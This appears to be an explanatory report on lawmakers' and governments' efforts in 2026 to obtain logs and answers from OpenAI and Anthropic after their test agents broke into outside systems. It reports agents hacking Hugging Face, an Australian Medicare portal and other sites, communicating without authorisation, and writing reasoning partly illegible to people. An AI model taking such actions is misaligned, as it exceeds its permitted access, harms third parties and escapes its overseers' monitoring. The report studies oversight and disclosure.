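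In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked outside companies in three incidents during tests.

An incident log is a more basic document than a model card. It records each step an agent took, often with the reasoning the model wrote as it worked, so readers can check the company's account against it. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments include publishing logs, so lawmakers couldn't accuse either company of breaking those promises by withholding them.

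### The letters of 10 August

The first congressional request was bipartisan. On 3 August, Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). They wanted to know how the models had got round OpenAI's safeguards and why the company hadn't noticed sooner.

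A week later Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, made a more demanding request with his colleague Doris Matsui. Their letter to OpenAI asked the company to release the logs to the public and answer 23 questions by 24 August (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). They sent Anthropic a similar letter the same day. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, counted 51 signatures, 29 on the letter to OpenAI and 22 on the one to Anthropic. All 22 people who signed the Anthropic letter also signed the other, so there were 29 signers in total. All of them were Democrats, the minority party in the House.

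Many of the 23 questions concerned facts that only OpenAI could supply. The members asked when the company first learned of the breach and what instructions and scoring rules it had given the models. They also asked how often in the past year a model in use inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorised boundary and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone.

In one question, the members returned to the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had left out certain safeguards because it judged that the model couldn't work independently for long periods. The members wrote that OpenAI's models now "clearly demonstrate such autonomous capabilities" and asked what the company was doing to comply with its own framework.

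The questions to Anthropic were similar. *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026), a press release from Casar's office, lists some of them, including whether anyone had warned the company of the risk and why its testing partner had failed to detect the incidents.

### What the companies sent back

Anthropic replied on 24 August, the deadline. OpenAI replied a week late, on 31 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates OpenAI's reply to 2 September, but Casar gave the date as 31 August when he wrote back to the company.

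Neither company supplied the logs. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had handed over some of them, but this is probably a misunderstanding, since Casar told the company it had "failed to release the logs". OpenAI mostly referred the members to material that was already public: a conference presentation, a blog post, the outside researchers' assessments, and technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. It also said its engineers were building a way to shut AI systems down automatically, which it had already described publicly.

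Anthropic replied on time but, by Casar's account, didn't fully answer most of the questions. It said that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs, that the earliest incident was in April, and that nobody had noticed it for about three months. Casar (2026) replied that the company had begun its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, and that he saw no sign Anthropic would otherwise have found the incidents. Anthropic had also run follow-up experiments on its models' behaviour, but told the members little about the results.

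Anthropic also assured lawmakers that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs.

### The reports of 26 August

On 26 August, between the deadline and its reply to Congress, OpenAI published a full technical report on the Hugging Face breach. METR, the non-profit that compares companies' safety frameworks, published an independent assessment the same day. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI without payment from the company.

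The letters probably had little to do with either publication. OpenAI had disclosed the breach on 21 July, issued further statements on 28 July and 4 August, and presented the case at a security conference on 6 August, all before Casar wrote. It was already under pressure from the breach and would have found it hard to stop publishing.

OpenAI's report was candid in places. The company acknowledged that an internal team had seen its models communicating without authorisation in late May, and that nobody had told more senior staff how significant this was.

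The outside assessment was narrow. According to Casar, the researchers could investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded events in May, and they concentrated on its last week. They did not see all of the models' output or review how OpenAI conducted its own investigation. They warned that they could not rule out errors in their analysis, which relied partly on AI.

These limits matter most for establishing what OpenAI's staff knew and when. The researchers did not determine when the company became aware of the unauthorised behaviour. According to Casar, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests continued both times. The logs alone might not show who read those warnings, but together with internal messages they could.

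### Casar's reply of 2 September

On 2 September Casar wrote to both companies again. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), his office said that neither had been as transparent as the members had requested. His main objection to OpenAI's answer concerned the outside assessment. "Providing hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release," Casar (2026) wrote.

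He was right that the members had not asked for this. Supervised access still has some value, because METR, unlike Google's anonymous testers, could contradict the company under its own name. But three people working for six days under OpenAI's supervision could check only part of the company's account, and nobody else could verify their findings.

Publishing everything would also have been risky, because the logs probably contain working attack methods and stolen credentials that other attackers could use. OpenAI could have met much of the request by publishing edited logs or by showing the full ones to congressional staff in confidence.

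Casar listed nine questions that OpenAI had left unanswered, including how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, whether it had told any government agency about the breach, and what had happened to the data the models took. METR and OpenAI had both described the task that OpenAI set the models, but neither had released the wording. Another question was how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but did not describe or count them.

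Casar asked Anthropic whether it would publish a report as detailed as OpenAI's, including METR's full findings, and by what date. Two days earlier, Anthropic had committed to further investigation and a review by METR. He gave both companies a new deadline of 15 September, and neither is known to have answered by then.

### The senators' requests

Casar also wanted public hearings, but at first he made no progress. On 4 September, Irwin (2026) reported that 20 representatives had asked the Speaker of the House to schedule them (*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). A congressional aide told her that such requests had disappeared "into the August recess void". She found no committee preparing a hearing.

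Interest revived the following week, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the industry. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI a six-page letter opening an investigation. He wanted answers to 16 questions and a wide range of documents by 1 October, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026), which first reported the letter. Hawley asked about every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised testing environments or outside systems, whereas Casar had asked about a single year.

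Hawley also charged that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its own report, particularly about the unreleased model that accounted for 95% of the agents' attack activity. He added that the outside researchers hadn't been able to question the model. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to keep those details secret. Hawley couldn't rely on SB 53's redaction rules, because they cover only documents the law requires and OpenAI had published its report voluntarily.

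Two Democratic senators made narrower requests. Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI about earlier incidents and wanted answers by 24 September. Blumenthal (2026) also objected to changes at OpenAI that he thought would make the same kind of investigation harder in future. On 10 September, Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information they could use to assess its models. His request would have been the easiest to grant safely because the agencies could have studied sensitive material without publishing it, but the public would have learned less as a result.

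OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told the press that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). That was true, and the report gave the public more than Google or xAI had offered in the disputes over model cards. But the statement was a weak answer to Hawley, who had read the report and was asking for what OpenAI had left out.

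The table lists the main requests from Congress and their known results.

| Request | What the lawmakers sought | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar and 28 others to OpenAI, 10 August | Public logs and 23 answers | 24 August | A partial reply on 31 August, without logs |
| Casar and 21 others to Anthropic, 10 August | Public logs and answers | 24 August | A partial reply on 24 August, without logs |
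| Casar to both companies, 2 September | Full answers and future findings | 15 September | No reply known |
| Blumenthal to OpenAI, 9 September | Answers about earlier incidents | 24 September | No reply known |
| Hawley to OpenAI, 9 September | 16 answers and internal documents | 1 October | No documents known |
| Van Hollen to OpenAI, 10 September | Access for federal agencies | Immediate | No reply known |

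"No reply known" doesn't prove that OpenAI sent nothing. Congressional offices often keep what they receive private, especially during an investigation.

### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley held a hearing the day before his deadline. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that he had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but that Altman declined, according to Hawley. The senators heard instead from METR's president, Chris Painter, and other outside witnesses. Painter told them how many agents had taken part in the attack and how many messages the agents had exchanged, figures METR had published in August.

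The senators therefore learned more about why they lacked information than about the incident. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents might never become public. Painter urged companies and the government to report more incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said researchers had found that one OpenAI model's written reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable to people. If that becomes common, a company could release every log and still leave readers unsure what its agents had been trying to do.

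Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing closed without agreement on next steps. There is no public sign that Congress subpoenaed OpenAI or Anthropic afterwards. Mother Jones doubted from the start that OpenAI would comply with Hawley, and saw his investigation as a mild concession to public anger. Its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the magazine's prediction has been correct so far.

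### Incidents that came out late

While lawmakers waited for answers, more incidents became public one at a time. Irwin relayed a Reuters report of 4 September that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website in May, and that OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The table compares the delays in four cases with known dates.

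| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | First known disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three incidents | From April 2026 | After its review began on 23 July | July |
| OpenAI agents on a German website | May | Weeks before 4 September | Reuters, 4 September |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal | 18 June | August | Email to the government, 10 September |
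| OpenAI agent and the New South Wales government | The week before 6 October | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours |

The German and Australian cases weaken OpenAI's claim to have been open with Congress. OpenAI apparently knew of the German incident, and perhaps the Australian one, when it replied to Casar on 31 August. He had asked how many such events there had been. OpenAI mentioned "activities in May and June" only in a footnote, and the dates of both incidents fit that description. A fuller answer would have told him about the German case before Reuters reported it.

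OpenAI sent the notice to Australia a day after Hawley demanded a list of incidents, but nothing beyond the dates suggests that his letter hurried it. The company had been reviewing its past tests since the Hugging Face breach.

### What the Australian inquiry obtained

OpenAI's agent had entered a portal holding non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI said the agent had not accessed any personal health records. The company emailed its 10 September notice to a publicly available address, and the public learned of the breach only when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it about two weeks later.

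On 6 October a parliamentary committee that was already studying AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney. Altman declined to appear there too, but the company sent Jason Kwon, the strategy chief who had answered US senators' questions in 2024. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, Kwon opened with an apology and said OpenAI's response "was not good enough".

Kwon also told the 12-member committee that the delay arose because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. When a member asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he conceded that it should have. His explanation plausibly accounts for the choice of the wrong recipient, but it doesn't explain why a technical notice took weeks.

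The committee also got commitments from Kwon, who said OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, even before it understood what had happened, and would support a mandatory system for disclosing incidents. He said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. It had already alerted New South Wales to a separate hack within 48 hours. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that OpenAI also urged Congress to adopt national rules, including on incident reporting, as Hawley's investigation began.

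Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that the company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no Australian breach. The search was much larger than the 141,006 runs Anthropic had described to Casar in August. Orr's answer was also more direct than the one Casar had received about whether further incidents existed.

The Australian government had an advantage over Congress because the agent had entered its own systems. OpenAI owed it an explanation as an affected party, an obligation it did not have to members of Congress asking about a private company. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair in a country that was considering new regulation. But the Australians, too, got an account of events and not the logs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported on emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra. Those messages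 help show who knew about the breach and when, which is part of what Casar and Hawley were trying to establish about OpenAI.

### What formal powers added

A letter from a member of Congress is a request. Committees can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding orders to testify or produce documents, but Casar's party controlled no House committees. Hawley chaired a subcommittee, so he was better placed to seek a subpoena, but he also began with a letter.

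On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter with more legal weight, ordering it to preserve its records. The order, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), included all material on internal complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards. The attorneys general warned that failing to keep this material could lead to court sanctions if litigation followed. They obtained no documents through the letter, but it made deleting records risky for OpenAI even before any lawsuit.

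Four AI companies testified under oath at the New York City Council's hearing on 5 October, something OpenAI's Sam Altman had avoided in Washington. Meta agreed to appear without a subpoena, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, according to its Speaker, Julie Menin, in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend, despite a subpoena from the city. Menin complained that the four companies gave few direct answers and that none could quantify the risk of a catastrophe.

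California had the strongest domestic tool, a subpoena compelling OpenAI to provide information, but its experience is the most discouraging. The subpoena did not mean that investigators had found a violation, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to supplying the information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). If the state's disputed account of what it received is right, the subpoena produced little more than Casar's letter had.

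Other authorities had formal powers they could still use. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Since 2 August, the European Commission had been able to order a general-purpose model off the EU market, a much larger threat than any American legislator could make.

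A lawsuit is the most likely way to obtain the logs themselves. Each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can punish a refusal. California's case could therefore force OpenAI to hand over records it has kept from Congress. So could a suit that an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed on 29 September. OpenAI calls the group's suit "completely without merit". Even if the plaintiffs obtain the logs, the public might not see them until much later, because judges often let companies keep such documents confidential.
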